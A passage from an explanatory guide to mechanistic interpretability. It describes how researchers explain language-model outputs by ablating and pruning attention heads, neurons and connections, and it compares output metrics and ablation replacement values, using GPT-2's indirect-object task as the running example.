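# Explaining language model decisions by pruning neurons and attention heads

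## Explaining an output by removing parts of the model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by an automatic training process, and reading those numbers gives little idea of why the model produced one word rather than another. In one family of explanation methods, researchers switch off parts of a trained model, run it again on the same text and see whether the output changes. They look for a small set of parts that gives nearly the same output with the rest switched off, and they offer that set as an explanation. Anyone with a copy of the model can test the explanation by switching the parts off and on.

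### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers.

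Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the vector at any position in the text is a running sum of the original token vector and everything that the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step that one layer performs as

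$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where $h^{l}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what the attention part adds and $f^{l}$ is what the feed-forward part adds. (The equation leaves out some rescaling steps.) The sum is what makes removal practical: a researcher can take out one term and leave the others in place. The effects do spread, though, because every later layer takes the altered sum as its input.

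The attention part consists of attention heads, 12 per layer and 144 in all in GPT-2 small. A head moves information from one position in the text to another. At the last token, for instance, it assigns a weight to each earlier token, collects information from their residual streams in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the last token's stream. Programmers usually write the heads of a layer as one large matrix calculation. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding up the outputs, so removing a single head is a well-defined operation.

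The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, and its units are neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple non-linear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, determines how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. They are also harder to interpret than attention heads. Elhage and colleagues reported much less success with them, and much of the later work on explanation also concentrates on heads.

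Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and GPT-2 small has more than 100 million of them. They stay the same from one run to the next, whereas activations depend on the text. Researchers remove a weight by setting it to zero, and they usually remove a neuron or head by overwriting its output while the model is running.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

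### A running example

Most people would continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John", and GPT-2 small usually does the same with sentences of this kind. This task is called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built a test set for it from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects, with the two names in either order. A simple rule solves all of these sentences: list the names (Mary, John, Mary), remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

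The usual measure of the model's decision is the logit difference, here the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the difference fixes how much more probable one name is than the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{John})}{P(\text{Mary})} = e^{\,\text{logit}(\text{John}) - \text{logit}(\text{Mary})}$$

Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name, which scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. In a sentence with a difference of 3.56, "John" would be about 35 times as probable as "Mary". The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since many other words can follow "to". Rai and colleagues recommend the logit difference over the plain probability because it cancels out the effect of components that raise both names at once. For example, a head that makes any name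 more likely after "gave the apple to" does not help the model choose between John and Mary.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on the same task. The gap from 99.3% is probably due to stricter scoring, under which the right name must rank above every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name.

GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards, and results about it may not carry over to larger models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affect the answer did not attend to the two names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism. However, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes heads in Llama 3.2-1B, a newer model from Meta, whose roles in this task mirror those of heads in GPT-2. Researchers still use the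 example mainly because they know so much about it and can compare a new method's results with earlier ones.

### Ablation and pruning

Ablation means replacing a component's output during a run with a value that does not carry its normal information. The component can be a weight, a neuron, a head, a layer or a connection between two of these. If the logit difference for the apple sentence is 3.5 and ablating one head reduces it to 1, the model's preference for "John" depended heavily on that head, at least in this sentence. The replacement value might be zero, an average over many sentences or the output from a different sentence, and a poor choice can put the model into internal states it never reaches in normal use.

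Pruning removes all the components that seem unimportant and keeps the rest, which form a subnetwork, called a "circuit" in many papers. The choice of what to remove covers the whole model and may be based on many ablations, each of which is a single test, or on estimates of their results that take less compute.

A mask is a list with a one for each component that stays in the model and a zero for each component that is removed. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a mask over them has 144 entries, and there are 2^144 possible masks, a number with 44 digits. Because nobody can try them all, researchers give each component an importance score or use an optimisation method to search for a good mask.

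Sparsity is the share of components that the mask removes, so a sparsity figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted as a component. Working largely by hand, Wang and colleagues found a subnetwork of 26 heads for the indirect-object task. Keeping 26 of 144 heads gives a sparsity of 82%. But they counted a head separately at each position in the sentence, because a head may matter only at one word. Counted that way, the subnetwork keeps only 1.1% of the units, a sparsity of 98.9%.

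Most research on pruning aims to compress models rather than explain them, making them smaller and cheaper to run while keeping them accurate. The two purposes can involve similar measurements. For example, *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) masks each attention head, measures how much the model's error rises, and uses the results to choose which weights to delete. Compression produces a smaller model to use in place of the original, whereas explanation uses the pruned model only as evidence about the original.

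A compressed model should give right answers, but a subnetwork that explains a decision should give the original model's answer even when it is wrong. If GPT-2 small wrongly prefers "Mary" in some sentence, the subnetwork should too. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) therefore search for the mask that changes the full model's predictions least at a given sparsity.

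Pruning to explain a model also rules out retraining. People who compress models often retrain what is left to recover lost accuracy, which is reasonable if they only want a good small model. But retraining can teach the remaining parts a new way to solve the task, and explaining that new way doesn't reliably explain the original model. Bhaskar and colleagues freeze every weight and train only the mask. They replace the values of removed connections with values from a slightly altered sentence, whereas compression methods set them to zero. Their procedure needs more memory than ordinary pruning.

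Bhaskar and colleagues removed more than 99.96% of the connections in CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, and the pruned model still matched the full model's performance at evaluating Boolean expressions (combinations of "true" and "false"). The test covered only that narrow task, so the result is not evidence that the rest of the model is useless.

### What makes such an explanation good

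Pruning a finished model is a post-hoc method because it explains the model after training rather than shaping it during training to be explainable. Examining GPT-2 small years after its release is post-hoc, for example, while a decision tree with ten readable rules can be understood without a post-hoc method. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, use the term more narrowly. They reserve "post-hoc" mostly for methods that assign credit to parts of the input and class head ablation as "mechanistic", though they note that the categories overlap.

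Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, while plausibility is how sensible it looks to people. A chart showing that some head attends strongly to "John" is a plausible explanation of the answer "John", but it is not faithful if removing that head changes nothing. Kadem and Zheng describe how this problem led researchers to move from observing attention to intervening on it. In experiments by Serrano and Smith in 2019, removing the tokens that received the most attention often had little effect, while removing tokens that received little attention sometimes ruined the result.

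Two more specific properties make faithfulness testable. The first is sufficiency, which means that the kept components reproduce the decision by themselves. For example, the model still scores "John" above "Mary" with every other head ablated. The 26 heads of Wang and colleagues retained 87% of the full model's average logit difference, or about 3.1 out of 3.56. However, the researchers left all the feed-forward layers running, and when they knocked out every feed-forward layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient without the other heads, but the experiment did not identify which neurons the decision also needs.

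Necessity means that the decision fails without the components. In the example, ablating the kept heads removes the lead of "John" over "Mary". A set of components can be sufficient without being necessary. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that runs two identical subnetworks side by side, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Removing just one changes nothing because the other still works. Many authors of papers on circuits, including Wang and colleagues and Bhaskar and colleagues, use "faithfulness" for what is called sufficiency here.

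### Where the method comes from

The word "ablation" came into artificial intelligence from biology, where it means removing part of an organism. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, used it in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition.

Pruning by estimated damage dates from around 1990. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla estimated how much deleting each weight of a digit-reading network would raise its error, then deleted the weights with the lowest estimates and retrained the network. They could remove about 60% of its 2,578 adjustable parameters with almost no change in error. Their main aim was a smaller and better network, but they also learned something about network structure. When they charted the estimates for a larger network of 10,000 parameters, they were surprised to find that whole groups were expendable, and they removed an entire layer. In *Second order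 derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) listed rule extraction among the possible uses of pruning. They also warned that the earlier method often removed the wrong weights, which matters even more when the surviving weights are supposed to explain something.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, explained a network's decisions by measuring the effect of removing parts of the network or its input. They worked with small networks that predate the transformer and erased single dimensions of word vectors, units inside the network, and whole input words. For each erasure, they recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, which is the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to that label.

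Some of Li and colleagues' findings complicate the method. With one widely used set of word vectors, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, dimension 26 became dominant instead. They then removed both and retrained again, and performance did not drop. Dimension 31 was important to the first network, but the tasks did not require it, because other dimensions held enough of the same information.

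Erasure could also reveal which words caused a mistake. Erasing "bonehead" from the film review line "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" made the network more likely to correctly classify the sentence as very positive. Li and colleagues then trained a second system to find the fewest words whose removal would change a decision. Pruning for explanation usually looks instead for the fewest components that preserve the decision. It therefore tends to find components that are sufficient for the decision, while Li and colleagues' search tends to find words that are necessary for it.

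### Access to the model, and the steps

Explaining an output this way requires access to the model's weights. An ablation changes numbers in the middle of a run, which outsiders cannot do when a company offers its model only through a chat window or a programming interface. OpenAI has not even disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, so outsiders cannot list their attention heads. Outside researchers can therefore use the method only on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, such as GPT-2 and the Llama models. A company can prune its own closed model and publish the explanation, but readers cannot repeat the tests.

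The procedure has these steps:

1. Fix the decision to explain, including the text, the answer, its rival and the measure.
2. Choose which kind of component to remove.
3. Choose what replaces a removed component.
4. Score the components by importance.
5. Search for a small subnetwork that keeps the decision.
6. Work out what the surviving components do, if possible in terms of concepts that people can name.
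7. Switch components off and on to test what-if questions.
8. Check the explanation for sufficiency and necessity, including on sentences that played no part in finding it.

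## Choosing the decision to explain and the parts to test

Before removing anything, a researcher has to decide how to measure a change in the output, which prompts (the texts given to the model) to run, and what kind of component to remove. Two researchers who choose differently can explain the same answer differently, and both may be right because they asked different questions about it.

### Measuring the change in the output

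Suppose a toy model can continue the apple sentence only with "John", "Mary" or "the". The table gives invented numbers for the full model and the model with one of two heads removed.

| | Full model | Without head A | Without head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "John" | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Logit of "Mary" | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Logit of "the" | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Logit difference ("John" minus "Mary") | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
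| Probability of "John" | 71% | 55% | 27% |
| Most probable word | John | John | the |
| Divergence from the full model | 0 | 0.07 | 0.46 |

Removing head A halves the logit difference, so "John" goes from 20 times as probable as "Mary" to 4.5 times. Accuracy, the share of prompts for which the model ranks the right answer first, stays the same because "John" is still more probable. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would discard head A as unimportant. But if two other heads each had the same effect and the effects added up, removing all three would make "Mary" more probable than "John".

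Removing head B leaves the logit difference between "John" and "Mary" at 3 but makes "the" the most probable word. Head B therefore helps explain why the model wrote "John" rather than "the", but not why it gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary".

The last row of the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for every word:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

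Here $P(w)$ is the full model's probability for word $w$ and $Q(w)$ is the pruned model's. The divergence is zero only if the two models give every word the same probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it a good measure for comparing a model's whole output rather than its performance on one task. It is too broad for the choice between two names because it also counts changes in the probabilities of unrelated words.

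The measure can change the result in real models too. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied where GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, retrieves facts about a subject. They replaced the outputs of feed-forward layers with values from another run, five layers at a time, and scored the same replacements by probability and by logit difference. The last token of the subject's name appeared much more important when scored by probability. When they altered prompts by swapping words, their ratio for the effect at that token was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

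Zhang and Nanda also argue that probability can overlook components that push against the right answer. For example, suppose the right answer is "John", the only other candidate is "Mary", and the logit of "John" is 5 lower. "John" then has a probability of 0.7%. A component that lowers its logit by another 2 reduces the probability to 0.1%, a drop of only 0.6 percentage points, but it changes the logit difference by 2.

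*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a study of the indirect-object task, reports both the fall in logit difference and the share of answers that flip, and treats the first as the better measure of how well an intervention worked.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the researcher also has to decide what to compare the right answer with. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses questions with four options and compares the change in the right option's logit with the average change across all four. Some components help the right option only by lowering the logits of the others, and measuring the right option's logit alone would miss them.

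Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, but they consider agreement among several measures stronger evidence than any one alone. They think the choice of measure matters most while a researcher is still looking for the important components. Once the researcher has a candidate subnetwork and only wants to confirm it, they expect all reasonable measures to agree. A researcher can also measure something inside the model instead of its output. For example, to find out what controls a head that copies names, the researcher can measure how strongly the head attends to the indirect object.

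### One prompt or many

Someone who asks why a model gave a particular answer wants an explanation of one run. Most circuit research instead averages importance scores over hundreds of prompts of the same kind to find the components behind a general skill, such as picking the right name. The average might not describe any single answer well.

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for the connections behind single answers. They estimated how much each connection affected the logit difference, kept a fixed number of connections with high estimated effects, and scored how closely the pruned model matched the full one. A score of 1 means that pruning left the logit difference unchanged, and 0 means that pruning changed it at least as much as removing the key information from the full model's prompt would.

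Scoring connections on one prompt worked badly at first. In GPT-2 small, with a budget of 1,000 out of 32,491 connections, subnetworks found from single indirect-object sentences recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while a subnetwork found from the whole set of sentences recovered about 65%. Harder questions took far more connections. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the method did not beat choosing connections at random until it kept about 100,000 of the 386,713 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Wu and Barez attribute the poor results to noise in the scores, which averaging over many prompts reduces, and to scoring connections one at a time, which ignores their joint effects.

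To solve this, they had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question, then scored the connections separately on the original and on each paraphrase. They built a subnetwork of the same size from each of the ten sets of scores, tested all ten on the original question and kept the best. With 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the total, the best subnetwork scored about 0.6 on average across nine MMLU subjects. Using the original question alone, they needed about 200,000 connections to reach the same score. Averaging the scores over the paraphrases didn't help, possibly because averaging lowered the scores of connections that mattered only for the original wording.

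One example question is about the most likely cause of leg pain in a man with sarcoidosis. The full model chose "avascular necrosis of the femoral head" with a probability of 81%, and the subnetwork chose the same answer with a probability of 56%. Measured by accuracy, the two match perfectly, even though the subnetwork was much less confident.

Choosing the best of ten subnetworks by the same score that is then reported lets luck raise that score. But luck alone cannot explain the results, because the best of ten random subnetworks stayed near 0.2 on the astronomy questions until it had more than 50,000 connections. Wu and Barez also removed only the chosen connections and kept the rest, and the scores were low. They were also low for the weaker methods, so this test does little to show that the best subnetwork is the right one.

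The selected connections also vary a lot. For one indirect-object sentence, Wu and Barez compared seven subnetworks of 500 connections each: one from the original sentence, five from other sentences used as paraphrases, and one from the whole task. Only 66 connections appeared in all seven. Those 66 are a safer basis for an explanation than any one subnetwork's full 500.

The result also depends on which prompt the researcher contrasts with the original. Wu and Barez replaced each exam question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and kept the options, so their subnetworks contain connections that relate the question to the options. An earlier benchmark changed the option labels from letters to numbers. According to Wu and Barez, that contrast mostly picks out connections that match labels and have little to do with why the model treated an answer as correct.

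Explaining a whole task has a different problem, which is that the model may not handle all of the task's prompts in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took four tasks:

- indirect object identification
- adding numbers
- continuing a repeated sequence
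- entity binding, in which the prompt lists several objects with the box that each is in, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes

They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, differing in complexity (two people or three), syntax (active or passive) or domain (names or single letters). For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a subnetwork and 200 others to test it. They then tested the subnetwork on related variants of the same task and counted a failure only if the score dropped by more than the noise they had estimated by resampling.

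| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The two subnetworks each worked on the other's variant in fewer than a third of the 136 pairs. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, a subnetwork found from questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where 1 again means a full match.

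These numbers are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than they may seem, because entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs and the totals mostly reflect that one task. Success in only one direction could also mean that the harder variant uses everything the easier one does, plus something more. As Rai and colleagues acknowledge, the clearest evidence comes from the seven pairs that failed in both directions. But four of those seven are from the indirect-object task, where only 3 of 21 pairs worked in both directions. A subnetwork found on one set of apple-type sentences therefore can't be assumed to explain a sentence with three people in it.

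Rai and colleagues also found that a subnetwork can score highly even when it combines several mechanisms. Using an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts, they found a single subnetwork in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 5% of the connections. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The subnetwork found from addition prompts alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found from entity-binding prompts alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the connections in the mixed subnetwork, 28% belonged to both single-task subnetworks, 15% only to the addition one and 55% only to the entity-binding one. Someone who saw only the mixed subnetwork's two high scores might have concluded that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

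They propose sorting prompts by which connections matter for each one, then finding a separate subnetwork for each group. This put the two variants in different groups in all seven of the pairs that failed both ways. In four of the seven, the resulting subnetworks also clearly worked on different variants, compared with two under random grouping. For the other 129 pairs, the sorting was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also gave the method the number of variants in advance, which nobody would know for ordinary prompts.

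To explain one answer, it seems best to find a subnetwork using that answer's prompt, then test it on rewordings and report which ones it still works on. A subnetwork that works only on the original wording may be an artifact of the scoring, and one that works on a whole task may include components that aren't needed for this answer.

### Layers, heads, neurons, connections or weights

The choice of component determines how detailed an explanation can be. These are the options in GPT-2 small:

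| Component | Number | What removing one takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 12 | The work of all its heads and neurons |
| Attention head | 144 | Everything the head adds to the residual stream |
| Neuron | 36,864 | The vector that the neuron adds to the stream |
| Connection | 32,491 | What one head or feed-forward layer passes to one later component |
| Weight | More than 100 million | One number in one calculation |

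Removing a whole layer doesn't explain much because the layer does too many things, and a single weight rarely has a meaning anyone could describe. Most researchers therefore choose heads, neurons or connections. Heads are few enough to remove one by one. Cutting connections separately shows which later components depend on a head's output. Wu and Barez, and Rai and colleagues, worked with connections but treated each feed-forward layer as a single block, so their subnetworks cannot show which neurons inside a layer matter.

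### Neurons with several meanings

Neurons would give more detail, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features of the text. One neuron might be active for legal language, DNA sequences and Hebrew. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns, each spread across many neurons.

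Polysemantic neurons weaken an explanation in two ways. First, if a neuron that responds to both first names and cooking terms remains after pruning on the apple sentence, we know that the answer depends on it but not which of its roles was involved. A label based on its activity in other texts could easily be wrong. Second, because features overlap across neurons, the feature "first name" may be spread over dozens of them. Removing one may change very little even if the model relies heavily on the feature.

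For this reason, many researchers replace neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, questioned whether this replacement is necessary. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as whether it continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a subnetwork and 40 other pairs to test it. Their measure was the logit difference between the two verb forms.

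Keeping only about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the logit difference, and removing only those neurons did almost as much damage as removing all of them. Neurons therefore gave explanations about as small as autoencoder features did. Arora and colleagues attribute the poorer results of earlier work partly to researchers removing single numbers from a feed-forward layer's output, where the contributions of all its neurons are already mixed together. Removing the neurons themselves gave subnetworks about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating importance closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features.

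The experiment shows that the decision needs few neurons, but not that each neuron has a single meaning, since two hundred polysemantic neurons could pass the same test. It also removed only neurons and left the attention heads running, so it does not explain how information about the subject reaches the verb. Subject-verb agreement is a simple choice between two forms of a word.

Arora and colleagues did try to interpret neurons in a second experiment, with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 important neurons for this question in the chat version of the model. They hand-picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written, and sorted them into six groups with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They had also excluded 12 neurons from their subnetworks by hand. Multiplying the activations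 of one group at a time by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states.

The five successes are good evidence that those neurons affect the answer in roughly the way their labels suggest. But choosing neurons because their descriptions make sense makes the subnetwork look simpler than it is, and it leaves 234 neurons unexplained. The labels for the 23 chosen neurons are also imprecise. For example, one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete subnetwork still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

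Other researchers still treat neurons as mixtures. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split the weights of single neurons into several directions, each linked to a small set of related words. The models they used included the same chat version of Llama.

Researchers now disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued that most neurons have one central concept that earlier researchers, himself included, had failed to recognise. His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. He now says it detects V-shapes. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model than GPT-2. Cammarata counted a neuron's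 positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and judged that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained.

In 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The 90% figure is for a different model, as thezvi points out, so the two are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. His tools have improved since 2023, but he has also broadened what he counts as one meaning.

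According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata calls the language-model audit preliminary, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also doubts anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. This matters because pruning can keep a neuron for one of its minor roles on a particular prompt. A label for the neuron's main role would then be wrong for the answer under study, even though it is accurate in general.

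## Choosing what replaces a removed part

Removing an attention head or neuron from a running model always means replacing its output with some value. The later layers still read the residual stream, and because the stream is a sum, leaving out a head's contribution is the same as adding a vector of zeros, which the later layers also respond to. The same component can look vital or useless depending on which value replaces its output.

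### Six replacement values

Let $A(x)$ be a component's normal output on the prompt $x$, and let $X$ be a random prompt from the task. The table lists the main values that can replace $A(x)$, all of which appear in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024).

| Ablation | Value put in place of $A(x)$ | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | None | Zero may be far from anything the component normally produces |
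| Gaussian noise | $A(x) + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ random | A sample of normal values, to set the size of the noise | It leaves some of the information in place and can create abnormal values |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X)]$ | A set of prompts | The average may be a value that no prompt produces |
| Resample | $A(X)$ for one random $X$ | A set of prompts | It inserts information about an unrelated prompt |
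| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is an altered version of $x$ | A matching altered prompt for each prompt | Someone has to design the alteration, and some tasks don't allow one |
| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant that changes the outputs least | A set of prompts, and computing time to fit the constant | The fitted value may activate parts of the model that the task does not normally use |

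The names vary between papers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) use "resample ablation" for what the table calls counterfactual ablation, which takes values from a deliberately altered prompt. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, six of which took values from another prompt. The seventh, the indirect-object study by Wang and colleagues, used a mean.

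Zero ablation is the easiest to run, but there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in medical images, when replacing inputs rather than components, in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. Low values in pressure recordings from the oesophagus can indicate disease, so a baseline of zeros may resemble an ill patient's recording rather than missing data.

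Researchers usually add Gaussian noise to the token vectors at the start of a run, which damages the information that all later components receive. In a 2022 study of how language models recall facts, Meng and colleagues added noise with three times the normal standard deviation to the vectors for a subject such as "Eiffel Tower". When Li and Janson repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, the noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%. Overwriting the subject with a fitted constant reduced it to 8.7%, so the noise probably left some information about the subject intact.

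They then restored the normal outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at a time, at the last token. With noise, the best group of layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. With the constant, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%, a much sharper contrast between important and unimportant layers. Li and Janson fitted the constant to make recovery as high as possible, which partly explains the higher peak but not why the other layers recovered less.

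Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies from prompt to prompt and, as Miller and colleagues point out, preserve whatever is constant across the set. In the indirect-object sentences, for example, the next word is always a name. A head that only signals "a name comes next" has nearly the same output on every sentence, so replacing that output with its mean changes almost nothing. These methods are useful for explaining why the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary", but they would miss part of why it produced a name at all.

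A component's average output can still contain information about the prompt. Li and Janson averaged each component's output separately at each position, over 20,000 sentences. Only the longest sentences reach the last positions, so an average there might come from a single sentence and identify it. They pooled the late positions to avoid this. For zero and optimal ablation, they also did not ablate the padding token at the start of every prompt, because it is the same for all prompts and heads may attend to it when nothing else in the text is relevant.

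Resample ablation works better when the prompts line up word for word. In one common test task, the model completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year, and all the prompts share one template. With resample ablation, the subnetwork that Li and Janson found for this task had a divergence of 0.056 from the full model. For the indirect-object task, which has many templates, it was 1.779. With different templates, a word in one sentence often sits at the same position as an unrelated word in another, so the replacement inserts information about the wrong word.

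Counterfactual ablation avoids this by changing as few words as possible. For the apple sentence, the altered prompt could be "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave the apple to". Only the names differ from the original, and no name occurs twice, so the new prompt has no right answer. On the indirect-object task, Li and Janson's best subnetwork with this method had a divergence of 0.191.

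Not every question has such a matching prompt. One could test how the model handles "not" in "Paris is not a city in the country of" by deleting the word, but this moves every later word one position to the left. Questions about the order of two sentences, or about a misspelling that splits a word into extra tokens, have the same problem. For this reason, Li and Janson doubt that counterfactual ablation can be extended from artificial tasks to ordinary text.

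### Distribution shift

An ablation causes distribution shift when it produces internal states that the model does not reach in normal runs. Training adjusted the later layers to work only with normal states, so measurements of their response to an abnormal one may be poor evidence of how the model normally works.

The first neuron has an activation $a$ that stays between 4.9 and 5.1 on every prompt. A later component adds $-(a-5)^2$ to the logit of "John". In normal runs this term is always between −0.01 and 0. Zero ablation changes it to

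$$-(0-5)^2 = -25$$

which is an enormous change for a logit, so the neuron looks vital. Mean ablation sets $a$ to about 5 and the term to about 0, so the neuron looks idle. The later calculation does rely on the neuron staying near 5. But the neuron carries almost no information about which name to choose, because its value is nearly the same whatever the text. For explaining the choice of "John", mean ablation gives the better answer.

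The second neuron's value, $a$, is always either −1 or +1, equally often, so its mean is 0, a value it never takes. Suppose a later component adds $4a^2$ to the logit of "John". This term is 4 in every normal run. Mean ablation reduces it to 0, which makes the neuron look important even though switching it between its two normal values has no effect. Resample ablation sets $a$ to −1 or +1, so the term stays at 4 and the neuron correctly appears to have no effect.

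If the later component adds $4a$ instead, the neuron does help choose the name, since it raises or lowers the logit by 4. In this case, 0 reasonably represents "no information". Resampling would insert the wrong sign half the time, and each wrong sign would change the logit by 8. The better replacement therefore depends on what later components do with the value, which researchers usually don't know when they have to choose.

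The two versions differ because $4a$ is linear and $4a^2$ is not. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant to use if the output depends linearly on the component and error is measured by squared distance. Most calculations in a language model are not linear, so the mean can be a poor choice.

### Deletion and spoofing

Ablation can change the output in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the prompt, while spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information. A researcher who wants to know what a component contributes needs to measure the effect of deletion alone, but the change in output usually includes both effects.

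Suppose a model can answer only "John" or "Mary" and depends entirely on one head, which makes it certain of the right answer, "John". If a replacement removes the head's information and the model then gives each name a probability of 50%, as it should with no evidence for either, the divergence from the full model is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the head's output from a sentence whose answer is "Mary", the model becomes certain of the wrong name and the divergence is infinite. Both replacements remove the information that the answer is "John", but the second also adds the false information that it is "Mary".

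In this example, spoofing occurs without distribution shift because the inserted value is normal for another sentence. Spoofing can also combine information in ways that never occurred in training. If one head's replaced output points to "Mary" while other heads still carry information about "John", the later layers receive contradictory information, and the result may be incoherent rather than just wrong. In the first worked case above, the change of 25 under zero ablation is almost entirely spoofing because the neuron had hardly any information to delete.

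### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to keep spoofing as small as possible. They ask how well the model could have done without the component if everything else stayed the same. To answer this, they look for a single constant to use on every prompt:

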